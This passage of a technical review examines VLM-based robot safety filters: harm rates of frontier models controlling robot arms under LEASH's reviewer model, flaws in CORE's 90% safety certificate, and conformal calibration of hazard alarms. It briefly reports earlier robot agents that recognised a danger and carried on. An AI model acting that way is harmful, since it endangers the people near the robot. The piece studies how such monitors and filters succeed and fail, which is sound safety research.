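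In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models control robot arms directly. They counted a run as harmful if the robot did damage or created a danger, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. They then added LEASH, which gives the model written safety rules and has a second, faster model review the task, each action and each irreversible step. They ran 92 tasks three times each in simulation and 13 tasks once each on a real arm.

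| Model | Simulation | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The zero harm rates are encouraging but imprecise. With no harm in 13 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra's 92 simulated tasks, the corresponding limit is about 3%, if the three runs of each task count as one.

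These harm rates don't measure how often the models missed a hazard either. Part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement. A model may also recognise a danger and carry on, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports many earlier robot agents did. The models did poorly on the kind of task semantic safety filters are meant for, where the instruction is harmless but the obvious route is not, such as moving a cup past a laptop.

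Zhu and colleagues report something close to a miss rate for LEASH's reviewing model, Jev, a quick model that returns only a score or a choice. They used Jev because GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per review. Jev stopped about half of the dangerous tasks at the start, and the controlling model, which had the same safety rules, refused the rest. They also report that, with the two strongest GPT models in control, over 99.9% of the actions that Jev approved were safe. This figure alone doesn't show that Jev catches dangerous actions, because a reviewer that approved everything would also score 99.9% if only one in a thousand proposed actions were dangerous.

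None of these studies ran a 2026 frontier model and a small open model on the same scenes, so how much the frontier models improve on the ones robots can run on board is still unmeasured. The indirect evidence is mixed:

- On the construction photographs with a plain prompt, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the full system the scores were 0.93 and 0.89, so retrieval helped the small model far more than a switch to the large one would have.
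- In HazardArena, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised slightly more dangerous scenes than the newer Qwen3-VL-32B (86.7% against 83.3%) and answered in about half the time.
- Among the commercial models in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' tests, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed far more hazards than GPT-6.

A designer can't tell whether a small model will notice hazards nearly as well as a large one, or hardly at all, without testing it on the robot's own task.

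### What an average miss rate leaves out

A benchmark can only include hazards that somebody thought of. Chen and colleagues took their categories from a robot safety standard and a Google DeepMind report. Jindal and colleagues relied less on imagination by starting from hospital records, which contain many odd accidents but not the new kinds that robots will cause. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenes on which human raters disagreed, which makes the answer key more reliable but probably makes the benchmark easier than a real home, where some hazards are debatable.

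The mix of scenes matters as much. Going by the measured rates, a robot with the HazardArena safety layer would miss 0% of hazards if it met only electrical and fire hazards, and 50% if half its hazards were electrical and half concerned property, compared with the published average of 23%.

Dangerous scenes are also far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary life. If one scene in a hundred were dangerous, and the layer caught hazards and refused harmless scenes at its average rates, then in 1,000 scenes it would catch about 8 of the 10 hazards and refuse 99 harmless scenes. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistaken, which might well lead an operator to switch the layer off.

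Misses can also cluster in one type of hazard. Suppose a test has ten types of hazard and ten scenes of each type. Model A has a 10% chance of missing any hazard, independently each time. Model B recognises nine types perfectly and never recognises spilled oil. Both miss about 10 of the 100 hazards, but a robot using Model B would miss every oil spill, while one using Model A would miss about one in ten.

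| Situation | Model A misses | Model B misses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten types equally common | 10% | 10% |
| Office without oil | 10% | 0% |
| Garage where half the hazards are oil | 10% | 50% |
| All ten types equally common, three looks at each hazard | 0.1% | 10% |

The HazardArena layer resembles model B on property hazards, and the construction system's misses cluster in blurred images. The question of how misses are spread also applies to Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison of VLMs for CORE, which used 100 images.

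A designer can tell the two models apart only by counting misses for each hazard type, with enough scenes of each. With two scenes per type, model A would by chance miss both scenes of at least one type in about 10% of tests, and so look like model B. With five scenes per type, that probability falls to about 0.01%. The construction test set had 105 fall hazards but only one fire or explosion, so recall for that type could only be 0% or 100%.

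## CORE, which bounds the chance of missing a hazard over repeated looks

A moving robot usually sees a hazard several times before reaching it, so a VLM that misses the hazard in one image may still find it in the next. CORE, which Ravichandran and colleagues released as a preprint in February 2026, uses these repeated looks and the VLM's miss rate to bound the chance that a robot enters a dangerous area. The robot has a camera for colour and depth but no map. The user supplies only general guidelines, such as following pedestrian social norms, and Gemma 3 27B, an open VLM from Google, works out the constraints from the images.

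### From an image to a map of safe floor

Gemma outputs one list of predicates for safe regions and another for unsafe ones. It can use four spatial operators:

- ON(floor) selects the pixels of a surface.
- NEAR(desk) selects the pixels of an object that the robot could hit.
- AROUND(wet floor sign) selects the object and a band of pixels around it.
- BETWEEN(cone) selects the smallest convex shape that contains all the cones.

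The prompt describes categories, such as things that make their surroundings dangerous or barriers that signal "do not enter", rather than particular objects. It also gives rules for when each operator applies. Gemma must write a short justification before the predicates. On a set of 100 images, it got 91% of the safe predicates and 85% of the unsafe ones right. Without the operator rules, it got 80% of the unsafe predicates right. Without the justification, it got 61% of the safe predicates and 77% of the unsafe ones right.

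A segmentation model, SAM 3, finds the pixels for each predicate. The software treats a pixel as safe if it is in a safe region and not in an unsafe one, and treats all other pixels as unsafe. It then uses depth readings to place the pixels as points on a floor grid of 20 cm cells. A cell is safe if at least half of the points that have landed in it are safe. The barrier function h is the distance to the nearest edge of the safe area, and is negative outside it.

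The filter enforces the usual CBF condition with α(h) = 0.25h, so a robot driving straight at the edge at 0.35 m/s starts to slow down 1.4 m away. Because a single h covers all the hazards, two constraints can never conflict. Standing still always satisfies the condition while the robot is inside the safe area.

### Safe only if the model marks it

If someone leaves a toolbox on the floor and Gemma doesn't mention it, the robot still avoids it as long as SAM 3 segments the floor correctly. The toolbox's pixels are then outside ON(floor), so they count as unsafe. AEGIS would leave an unnamed object unprotected. Treating unmarked areas as unsafe also keeps the robot off a lawn if Gemma marks only the pavement as safe.

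The default doesn't help when the danger is on ordinary floor. If Gemma outputs ON(floor) but omits AROUND(wet floor sign), the robot avoids the plastic sign and drives across the wet floor beside it. The default also doesn't keep the robot out of the gap in a line of cones or the space around a person or a forklift. Four of the six dangerous tasks in the simulations by Ravichandran and colleagues involve these hazards, and the other two involve a kerb and a lawn.

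Even a correct AROUND predicate gives a buffer that shrinks as the robot approaches, because the software measures its width in pixels. The software extends the object's outline by about 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera, that is 64 cm sideways at a distance of 7 m but only 27 cm at 3 m, so the software relabels the outer part of the buffer as safe floor when the robot gets closer.

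### The blind zone

CORE's proof assumes that a map update never changes the robot's present position from safe to unsafe. The implementation nearly ensures this. It discards points less than 3 m from the robot, because nearby obstacles block the view and make Gemma's answers worse, and points beyond 7 m, where depth estimates are poor. Gemma takes 4.37 seconds on average and grounding takes another 0.75. The robot drives at most 1.8 m in that time, so the changed cells are usually still more than a metre away when the map updates.

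But the assumption is meant to ensure that perception identifies a hazard before the robot enters it. If Gemma misses a wet floor from every position between 7 m and 3 m away, the robot drives onto it. The assumption still holds, because the software ignores everything closer than 3 m and so no update declares the robot's position unsafe.

### The theorem

Let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe region that it has not detected. Let m(r) be a lower bound on the chance that one look detects an unsafe region at that distance. Ravichandran and colleagues then define

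X = c/(r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants that the designer chooses. X rises as the undetected region gets closer and reaches its maximum, c/ℓ, when the robot enters the region.

Suppose the robot looks k times from one place and detects nothing. If p₀(r) described where the nearest undetected region might be before these looks, the expected value of X afterwards is

E[X] = (1/Z) ∫ c/(r + ℓ) · (1 − m(r))^k · p₀(r) dr

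where Z is the integral of (1 − m(r))^k · p₀(r), so that the probabilities still add up to one. If nearby regions are easier to detect, each unsuccessful look makes it more likely that the undetected region is far away, and E[X] falls.

For example, suppose the region is equally likely to be 1 m or 3 m away, with a 90% chance of detection at 1 m and 50% at 3 m. The chance that it is at 1 m drops from 50% to 17% after one miss and to 0.8% after three. With c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, E[X] falls from 0.62 to 0.42 after one miss and to 0.33 after three.

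The designer also chooses a total risk δ and reserves a part of it, γ, for contexts in which m is too optimistic, such as a type of hazard that the VLM never recognises. Theorem 1 states that if the robot always takes enough looks to keep

E[X] ≤ c(δ − γ)/ℓ

then the chance that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most δ.

The reasoning starts from Markov's inequality, which implies that if X is never negative and averages at most a tenth of its maximum, it can be at its maximum at most a tenth of the time. Ville's inequality extends this from a single moment to a whole trajectory, under a condition discussed below. The union bound then adds γ.

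The risk δ is an average over contexts and environments. A robot that is safe on 99% of its trips in each of nine hospitals but only 9% of its trips in a tenth hospital can still meet a 90% safety guarantee.

### How the certificate reaches 90%

To get a value for m, Ravichandran and colleagues lower Gemma's 85% score on unsafe predicates to 75% to allow for sampling error. This allowance is reasonable because, if each of the 100 images is an independent trial, a model with a true rate of 75% would score 85% or more only about once in a hundred tests. But the images came from the same set-up as the experiments, so the allowance doesn't cover unfamiliar places. It also doesn't cover errors in segmentation or depth.

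In the certificate's next step, a robot drives straight at a hazard from 4 m away at 0.35 m/s. Each look takes about three seconds, so the robot covers 1.05 m between looks and has time for three. If the looks are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.25³, or 1.6%.

With c = 1, ℓ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the theorem's limit on E[X] is 1, and the maximum of X is 10. The chance of entering the hazard contributes 10 × 0.016 = 0.16, and late detections add 0.10, for a total of 0.26, well under the limit.

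The formula with Z would give almost no benefit here, and this calculation does not use it. The certificate sets m to 75% at nearly every distance, and if detection is equally likely everywhere, the robot learns nothing from a miss about where the hazard is. In the example with two positions, the odds would stay at 50:50 after any number of misses.

The certificate's assumptions also don't match the robot. The three looks happen at 4 m, 2.7 m and 1.3 m, but the software discards everything closer than 3 m, so only the first would count. The three seconds are also too short, because Gemma and the grounding together take 5.1 seconds. The proof assumes that the sensing range is much larger than the initial safe radius, but both are 4 m.

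These mismatches can be fixed. The band between 7 m and 3 m is also 4 m wide, and at 5.1 seconds per look the robot gets at least two looks while the hazard is inside it. The chance that two independent looks both miss the hazard is 6.3%, still below 10%. Driving at 0.26 m/s would allow time for the third look.

### From one hazard to a whole trajectory

The proof has a more serious gap in its use of Ville's inequality. The inequality applies to a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with one euro and never borrows, the chance of ever reaching ten euros is at most 10%, however long the game lasts.

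CORE's rule is a weaker condition because it only limits the average of X at each time individually. Suppose a robot has an independent 10% chance of being in an undetected hazard at every step, and is otherwise so far from any hazard that X is nearly zero. The average of X is then about a tenth of its maximum at every step, which satisfies the rule. Yet the chance that the robot has entered a hazard is 65% after ten steps, and approaches 100% with more steps.

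Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that X may not be a supermartingale when it is below the limit. They argue that it is then an e-process, a more general kind of quantity to which Ville's inequality also applies. But *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines an e-process by a limit on its average at every stopping time, including those set by rules such as "stop when the robot first enters a hazard". In the example, this rule always stops at the maximum, ten times the limit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also distinguishes a limit on the average at one fixed time, which is enough for Markov's inequality, from the e-process that Ville's inequality requires.

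The certificate's own numbers fail the supermartingale condition. When the robot is 1.33 m from an undetected hazard, X is 0.70. The next look has a 25% chance of missing the hazard, in which case the robot enters it and X rises to 10. The expected next value is therefore at least 2.5, which is higher than the current 0.70.

For a single hazard this does no harm, because the chance that all three looks miss can be calculated directly. But a trajectory may pass many hazards, and each has a 1.6% chance of being missed on all three looks. The table assumes that looks are independent and that the nominal controller steers at every hazard in turn.

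| Hazards on the trajectory | Chance of entering at least one, three looks each | Two looks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 12.1% |
| 7 | 10.4% | 36.3% |
| 20 | 27.0% | 72.5% |

The 10% limit therefore fails at the seventh hazard with three looks and at the second hazard with two looks. Ravichandran and colleagues have a bound for one approach to one hazard, but their construction lacks the property needed to extend that bound to a trajectory of any length.

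The CORE paper cites a method from *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* as the model for its proof. In that earlier paper, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explicitly build a supermartingale from the barrier function before they apply Ville's inequality. They limit the guarantee to a fixed number of steps and call this limit critical, because a system exposed to unbounded random disturbances will eventually leave any bounded set. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give an example in which even the best command leaves a risk of at least 30% at each step, so no guarantee for unlimited time is possible.

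A designer could repair CORE's guarantee in the same way, by fixing the number of hazards in advance and dividing the total risk among them. For 20 hazards and a total risk of 10%, each hazard may contribute 0.5%. Four independent looks per hazard would be enough, since the chance of missing a hazard in all four is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But each look takes 5.1 seconds, so the robot would have to slow to about 0.2 m/s.

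### A detection can be outvoted

The theorem treats a hazard as harmless once a single look has detected it. But CORE's grid marks a cell unsafe only when more than half of its points are unsafe, so a look that misses the hazard counts as evidence that the floor is safe. If each look contributes the same number of points, at least two of three looks must detect the hazard. With only two looks, both must detect it, because a tie counts as safe.

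Looks don't contribute equally, though. For a level camera over a flat floor, the number of pixels covering a patch of floor falls with the cube of its distance. If the software keeps every pixel, a look from 3 m adds about 13 times as many points to a cell as a look from 7 m. The last look before the blind zone may then determine the outcome by itself. The table compares these rules for independent looks with a 25% miss rate.

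| Rule for marking a cell unsafe | Hazard left off the map, two looks | Three looks |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough (theorem) | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| More than half, equal weights | 43.8% | 15.6% |
| The last look decides | 25% | 25% |

Neither way of voting keeps the risk below 10%. Making every unsafe mark permanent would make the grid match the theorem, but false hazards would also accumulate. Gemma's error rate on safe predicates is 9%. If a harmless area had that chance of being falsely marked at each look, it would have a 25% chance of being blocked after three looks. Ravichandran and colleagues had trouble with false obstacles from depth noise, which may be why they chose a vote.

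### Looks that fail together

All the percentages so far hold only if the looks are independent. Ravichandran and colleagues recognise that real looks are correlated, and the reserve γ is meant to cover this by setting aside the contexts in which the VLM fails consistently.

The right value for γ depends on how the misses are spread. In each row of the table, a single look misses 25% of hazards on average.

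| Contexts in which every look misses | Miss rate per look elsewhere | All three looks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% |

If the VLM always misses the hazard in a tenth of contexts, the total risk can't fall below 10% however many looks it takes, even though it does better than before in all other contexts. With ten looks, the total risk in that row is still 10.0%.

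The preprint is inconsistent about γ. The main text assigns it a third of the allowed risk, or 3.3 of the 10 percentage points. The appendix, where the calculation appears, sets it to zero and states that this is not conservative. According to the appendix, the certificate would fall to 75% if it allowed for a VLM that fails in a quarter of contexts and works perfectly in the others. The difference between 90% and 75% comes from an assumption about correlation, not a measurement.

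The 100 images can't show which figure is right, because an average of 85% fits every row equally well after the same reduction to 75%. A better test would be to photograph each hazard from several points along an approach and count how often the VLM misses it in every photo. This would measure the quantity the certificate needs without assuming independence.

### Slow answers and late detections

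The number of looks also depends on how fast the VLM answers. Ravichandran and colleagues compared five open models on the 100 images, running each on a data-centre graphics card. The number of looks in the table assumes a speed of 0.35 m/s, a 4 m band, and no delay to the next query from grounding the previous image. The last two columns use each model's measured miss rate without the safety margin.

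| Model | Unsafe predicates right | Time per answer | Looks in 4 m | All miss, independent looks | All miss, same hazards each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s | 5 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 4.1 s | 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| Llava 34B | 56% | 6.0 s | 1 | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 26.6 s | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 2.7 s | 4 | 100% | 100% |

Llava 13B scored 0% because it never produced predicates in the required format.

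If misses are independent, the smaller Gemma is safer despite its lower accuracy, because it gets more than twice as many looks. The larger Gemma is safer if a model misses the same hazards every time. It is also safer with independent misses if each query has to wait for the previous image to be grounded. The smaller model then gets only three looks, and its risk rises to 3.6%, above the larger model's 2.3%. Ravichandran and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

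Qwen3-VL reasons at length before it answers, and the robot would drive 9.3 m in that time. The robot could cross the whole band between 7 m and 3 m without receiving a new answer. On a benchmark that ignores latency, this model would rank level with or above the smaller Gemma, but it would be useless on this robot at full speed.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) evaluated three VLMs in three robotic case studies. The models gave warnings before unsafe events, and the most suitable configuration depended on the safety objective as well as classification performance. The evaluation was offline, so no robot kept moving while a model computed its answer.

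The robot has even less time to react when a hazard moves. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.4 m/s while the robot drives toward them at 0.35 m/s, they cross the 4 m band in 2.3 seconds, about half the time Gemma 3 27B takes for one answer. The grid may also still hold many safe points for the floor where the person now stands. Ravichandran and colleagues list changing environments as future work.

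By comparison, the filter by Park and colleagues takes 49 milliseconds per update, including 19 for segmentation and 11 for the quadratic program. A robot at CORE's top speed would move less than 2 cm in that time. The filter is fast because it treats every detected object except the target as an obstacle, so it doesn't need a model to classify the floor around an object as safe or dangerous. A designer could combine the two approaches by using a slow VLM to select which objects need a buffer and a fast tracker to update the buffers' positions. This would help with a person the VLM has already detected, but not with one who has just come around a corner.

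### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. They used six unsafe tasks, in which the nominal controller steered the robot into a hazard, and six safe tasks, in which it did not. They ran each task five times from different starting positions.

One comparison system, the oracle, received the correct constraints in advance. Another, called No Context, used a language model to write general rules before the robot had seen anything. The third only avoided physical obstacles.

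| System | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| No Context | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Geometry only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

CORE prevented 93.3% of the unsafe tasks, close to the oracle's 96.6% and far above No Context's 16.6%. This is strong evidence that looking at the scene helps. The rules written in advance worked only in obvious cases, such as prominent warning signs. The geometric filter's 0% is less informative because the tasks were designed so that avoiding obstacles would not be enough.

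The test also measures completeness, unlike the 40-trajectory test of the tabletop robot. The researchers chose the hazards, so CORE lost points whenever Gemma omitted one. However, the prompt describes the same kinds of hazard that the tasks contain, including objects arranged in a line to block a path, so the results provide little evidence about hazards outside the prompt's categories.

CORE failed in three runs. In two, Gemma missed the constraint at key moments and correctly identified it too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour. In the third, noise in the depth readings created a false obstacle that blocked a safe task. The filter enforced every constraint that was on the map.

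Ravichandran and colleagues present the 93% success rate as empirical validation of the 90% certificate. But with 28 successes in 30 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval is 77.9% to 99.2%. A system with a true rate of 85% would succeed at least 28 times in 30 about 15% of the time. To show a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, they would have needed 61 runs with no more than two failures. The result does support the appendix's weaker figure of 75%, at least for tasks like these.

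Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 30 runs consist of six tasks repeated five times each. If Gemma often misses one kind of hazard, the five runs of that task are not independent tests. Each task was also built around one hazard, so the experiment could not measure how the risk grows along a trajectory with many hazards.

In laboratory tests on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%). It completed 13 of 15 safe runs and prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones. The geometric filter again completed every safe run but prevented none of the unsafe ones. The 95% confidence interval for CORE's success rate on the unsafe runs is wide, from 59.5% to 98.3%.

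The causes of failure differed from those in simulation. Gemma was too strict in one run and blocked a safe path. The other three failures, including both of the unsafe ones, came from grounding errors, in which the system put constraints in the wrong place or failed to detect the right objects. The certificate doesn't account for these errors because its detection probability is based only on Gemma's predicates. On Spot, a correct AROUND(person) predicate did not protect the person if the software drew the buffer in the wrong part of the room.

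## Alarms calibrated to a chosen miss rate

Ravichandran and colleagues took the VLM's miss rate as given and calculated how many looks would make up for it. In conformal prediction, the designer instead chooses an acceptable miss rate and uses labelled examples to work out how sensitive an alarm must be to achieve it. The method works with any model, even a poor one, but new cases must be comparable with the examples.

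Warning systems are the simplest application. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built one that warns a driver before another vehicle gets too close, and another that warns when a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. Each system may miss at most a share ε of the dangerous situations.

### Setting the threshold by rank

Suppose the system gives every situation a danger score, for example based on a model's prediction of how close another car will come. To calibrate the alarm, the designer collects situations that turned out to be dangerous (the calibration set) and computes their scores. With 99 such situations and ε = 5%, the designer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The alarm sounds whenever a score reaches the threshold.

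A new dangerous situation brings the total to 100 scores. If the new case is comparable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to be the lowest of the 100, the second-lowest, and so on. It falls below the threshold only if it is one of the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is 5 in 100. Ties can only reduce this chance, because the alarm also sounds when a score equals the threshold. In general, a threshold at the k-th lowest of N scores misses a new dangerous case with probability at most k/(N + 1).

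"Comparable" here means exchangeable, so the old cases and the new one are just as likely to occur in any other order. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition. If all the calibration cases come from dry roads and the new one comes from an icy road, the new case isn't exchangeable with the others, and its rank among them could be anything.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if the scores are useless. Luo and colleagues tested this by replacing the grasping system's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised an alarm for 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded. The number of false alarms under conformal prediction therefore depends on the quality of the score, even though the limit on misses does not.

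The threshold depends only on dangerous situations, so a designer can collect mostly dangerous cases without affecting the guarantee, even if danger is rare in normal use. Limiting the overall error rate instead would be a mistake. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example with noisy observations in which 12.5% of the cases are failures. The predictor with the fewest errors overall never predicts a failure, so it misses all of them even though it is right 87.5% of the time.

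### How many dangerous cases are needed

With N dangerous cases for calibration, the score of a new dangerous case has N + 1 possible ranks. Even a threshold at the lowest calibration score therefore has a miss probability of 1/(N + 1), so a 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 calibration cases. For a small limit ε, the minimum is about 1/ε.

With fewer cases, the system has to raise some alarms regardless of the score. If it has only nine, the lowest possible threshold misses 10% of dangerous situations. To halve this, the system could ignore the threshold half the time and sound the alarm, but then at least half of all safe situations would cause false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do better. They recommend about 1.5/ε cases, or roughly 30 for a 5% limit.

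For the driver-warning system, Trajectron++, an existing neural network, predicted where surrounding traffic would go. Successive moments of one drive are too similar to count as separate cases, so Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each recorded scene. With only 50 to 70 dangerous cases from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit. The system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. The dataset supplies labelled positions for the other vehicles, so the test covers errors in predicting where a car will go but not failures to detect one.

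The grasping system had a harder task. With the miss rate limited to 5%, it missed 5% of the failing grasps and gave false alarms for 11% of the good ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%.

### A 5% average can hide an unlucky calibration set

Farid and colleagues object that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected. A designer usually has only one. If the 99 cases in that set are unusually easy to recognise, their high scores push the threshold too high, and the alarm misses more than 5% of dangerous situations for as long as it is in use. In simulations of the toy problem, the average miss rate met the limit, but many individual alarms exceeded it.

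The spread is easy to compute if the cases are independent and no scores are tied. The true miss rate exceeds a value p only if fewer than five of the 99 calibration cases are in the lowest-scoring share p of all dangerous situations. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this. The example alarm's miss rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets, above 9% for one set in 20, and above 10% for one in 40.

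In Luo and colleagues' tests, the miss rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the 6% target. They consider this spread very low because the variance was only 0.0014. Some of the spread comes from the small test sets rather than the thresholds. They also argue, reasonably, that an average miss rate is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. But a manufacturer that installs the same threshold in every car would repeat the error from an unlucky calibration set in all of them.

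A designer can get a stronger guarantee from the same calculation by lowering the threshold until only a small share of calibration sets would exceed the limit. The table shows how this changes the threshold for a 5% limit.

| Dangerous cases | Threshold for 5% on average | Miss rate that one set in 20 exceeds | Threshold for at most 5%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 14.6% | None |
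| 59 | 3rd-lowest | 10.3% | Lowest score |
| 99 | 5th-lowest | 9.0% | 2nd-lowest |
| 999 | 50th-lowest | 6.2% | 39th-lowest |

The stronger guarantee therefore takes at least 59 dangerous cases instead of 19. With 99 cases, this guarantee moves the threshold from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest, which lowers the average miss rate to 2% but causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues estimate that such guarantees need on the order of 1/ε² cases, or about 600 here by their formula. The formula greatly overestimates the number needed for a single threshold because it ignores how little a small error rate varies.

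Farid and colleagues obtain their own guarantee from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a trained predictor with high confidence for the particular training set used. They choose a probability distribution over neural networks in advance and let training adjust it. The true error is then at most the training error plus

√((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where N is the number of training environments, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution. For δ = 1%, this penalty is at least 2.2 percentage points with 10,000 environments and at least 20 points with 99.

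One study used 20,000 simulated environments to predict a drone's crashes, half to choose the starting distribution and half to compute the bound. In the standard setting, the theoretical bound on the share of wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the measured share in simulation was 10.1%. In 30 real flights, the predictor caught all 11 failures, but with so few failures the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The method needs more data than conformal calibration, but its guarantee covers the training of the network as well as the choice of a threshold.

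### Learning what is unsafe from a person who stops the robot

These alarms need a definition of danger, such as a minimum distance between cars. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) relies instead on a person who watches simulated quadcopter flights and stops any that look unsafe. The software records the state at which the person stopped each flight. In later flights, it raises an alarm whenever the quadcopter comes within a distance r of a recorded state.

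To choose r, the software measures the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour. It sorts these N distances and takes the one with rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The unsafe region is the set of balls of radius r around the recorded states. Feldman and colleagues prove that a new unsafe state falls outside this region with probability at most ε, even though the same data determine both the centres and the radius.

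The lowest miss-rate limit that N stopped flights allow is again 1/(N + 1), or 3.8% for 25 flights. A lower limit would require a rank higher than N, so the only region sure to meet it would contain every state.

The guarantee applies to whole flights. States within a flight depend on one another, but each stopped flight contributes only its last state, so the recorded states are independent. A flight counts as a miss only if no alarm sounds at any point, so an alarm at the last state, when the person would have intervened, counts as a success even if it is too late to prevent a crash. Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping flights early, or marking a state several time steps before the failure.

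They tested the alarm on a quadcopter that flies through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. When the alarm used 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, its average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit with each of four ways of compressing the images. The safe flights don't affect the guarantee, but they reduce false alarms because the alarm can also check how close a state is to safe ones.

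A safety filter would also keep the quadcopter out of the unsafe region. Feldman and colleagues tried this on a second task, in which the controller did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of flights. Adding the region as a constraint reduced crashes to 32% of flights, mostly at the corners of obstacles. The calibration describes the original controller's failures. Once the filter prevents those, the remaining failures are by definition outside the region, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

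Their better solution uses the original controller until its planned path enters the region, then steers toward a past safe flight. This reduced crashes to 14%. The alarm stays calibrated until it sounds, because up to then the quadcopter flies just as it did during data collection.

### Calibrating a VLM scene by scene

To apply the method to a semantic safety filter, a designer could have software form candidate predicates by combining every detected object with every spatial relation. A VLM would give each predicate a danger score from 0 to 1, and the filter would add a constraint for each predicate that reaches the threshold.

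An alarm threshold set from the VLM's scores on a collection of true hazards can keep it from missing more than 5% of new hazards. However, the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of hazards in a scene, and with ten independent hazards it could reach about 40%.

The designer can avoid this by calibrating by scene. Each labelled scene gets the score of its lowest-scoring true hazard. If the VLM gives a wet floor sign 0.92, a row of cones 0.71 and a forklift 0.35, the scene's score is 0.35. With 99 scenes that contain hazards, the threshold is the fifth-lowest scene score. In a new comparable scene, the lowest-scoring hazard falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time. When it reaches the threshold, all the other hazards in the scene do too.

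This works for any number of hazards per scene and any correlation between their scores, so it doesn't need the independence that CORE's certificate assumes. But it requires a much lower threshold. With ten independent hazards per scene, the VLM must miss no more than about 0.5% of individual hazards. The threshold would then let in many more false hazards.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in software that predicts the movements of a person near a robot arm. The software draws a sphere around the predicted position of each of 13 joints at each of ten future time steps. Calibrating every sphere separately left a chance of up to 1.3% that at least one joint would be outside its sphere. Using a single threshold based on the worst score in each prediction lowered this limit to 0.05% but raised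 the median volume of the predicted region from 0.09 to 0.41 cubic metres.

With separate calibration, individual joints were outside their spheres 0.016% of the time, against a target of 0.01%. The excess may be due to a small failure of exchangeability, since the calibration and test recordings came from different people.

### Hazards without a score and unfamiliar buildings

A predicate gets a score only if it is on the list of candidates. If the detector does not pick up a puddle, the software never queries the VLM about it, so lowering the threshold cannot add the missing constraint.

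The effect of hazards missing from the candidate list on the guarantee depends on how the designer treats them during calibration. People can label the scenes without seeing the list and give each hazard that isn't on it a score of minus infinity. If this affects at most four of the 99 scenes, the fifth-lowest score is still finite, and the 5% limit covers overlooked hazards too. If it affects five or more, no usable threshold achieves 5%.

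Gemma, for example, got 85% of the unsafe predicates right in Ravichandran and colleagues' test. Suppose it never proposed the other 15%, and each scene had one hazard. About 15 of the 99 scenes would then have a score of minus infinity, and the lowest usable threshold would be the sixteenth-lowest score, which gives a miss rate of 16%. If the designer instead dropped those 15 scenes because they had no score, the 5% guarantee would cover only the hazards that Gemma proposed, and the total miss rate would be about 19%.

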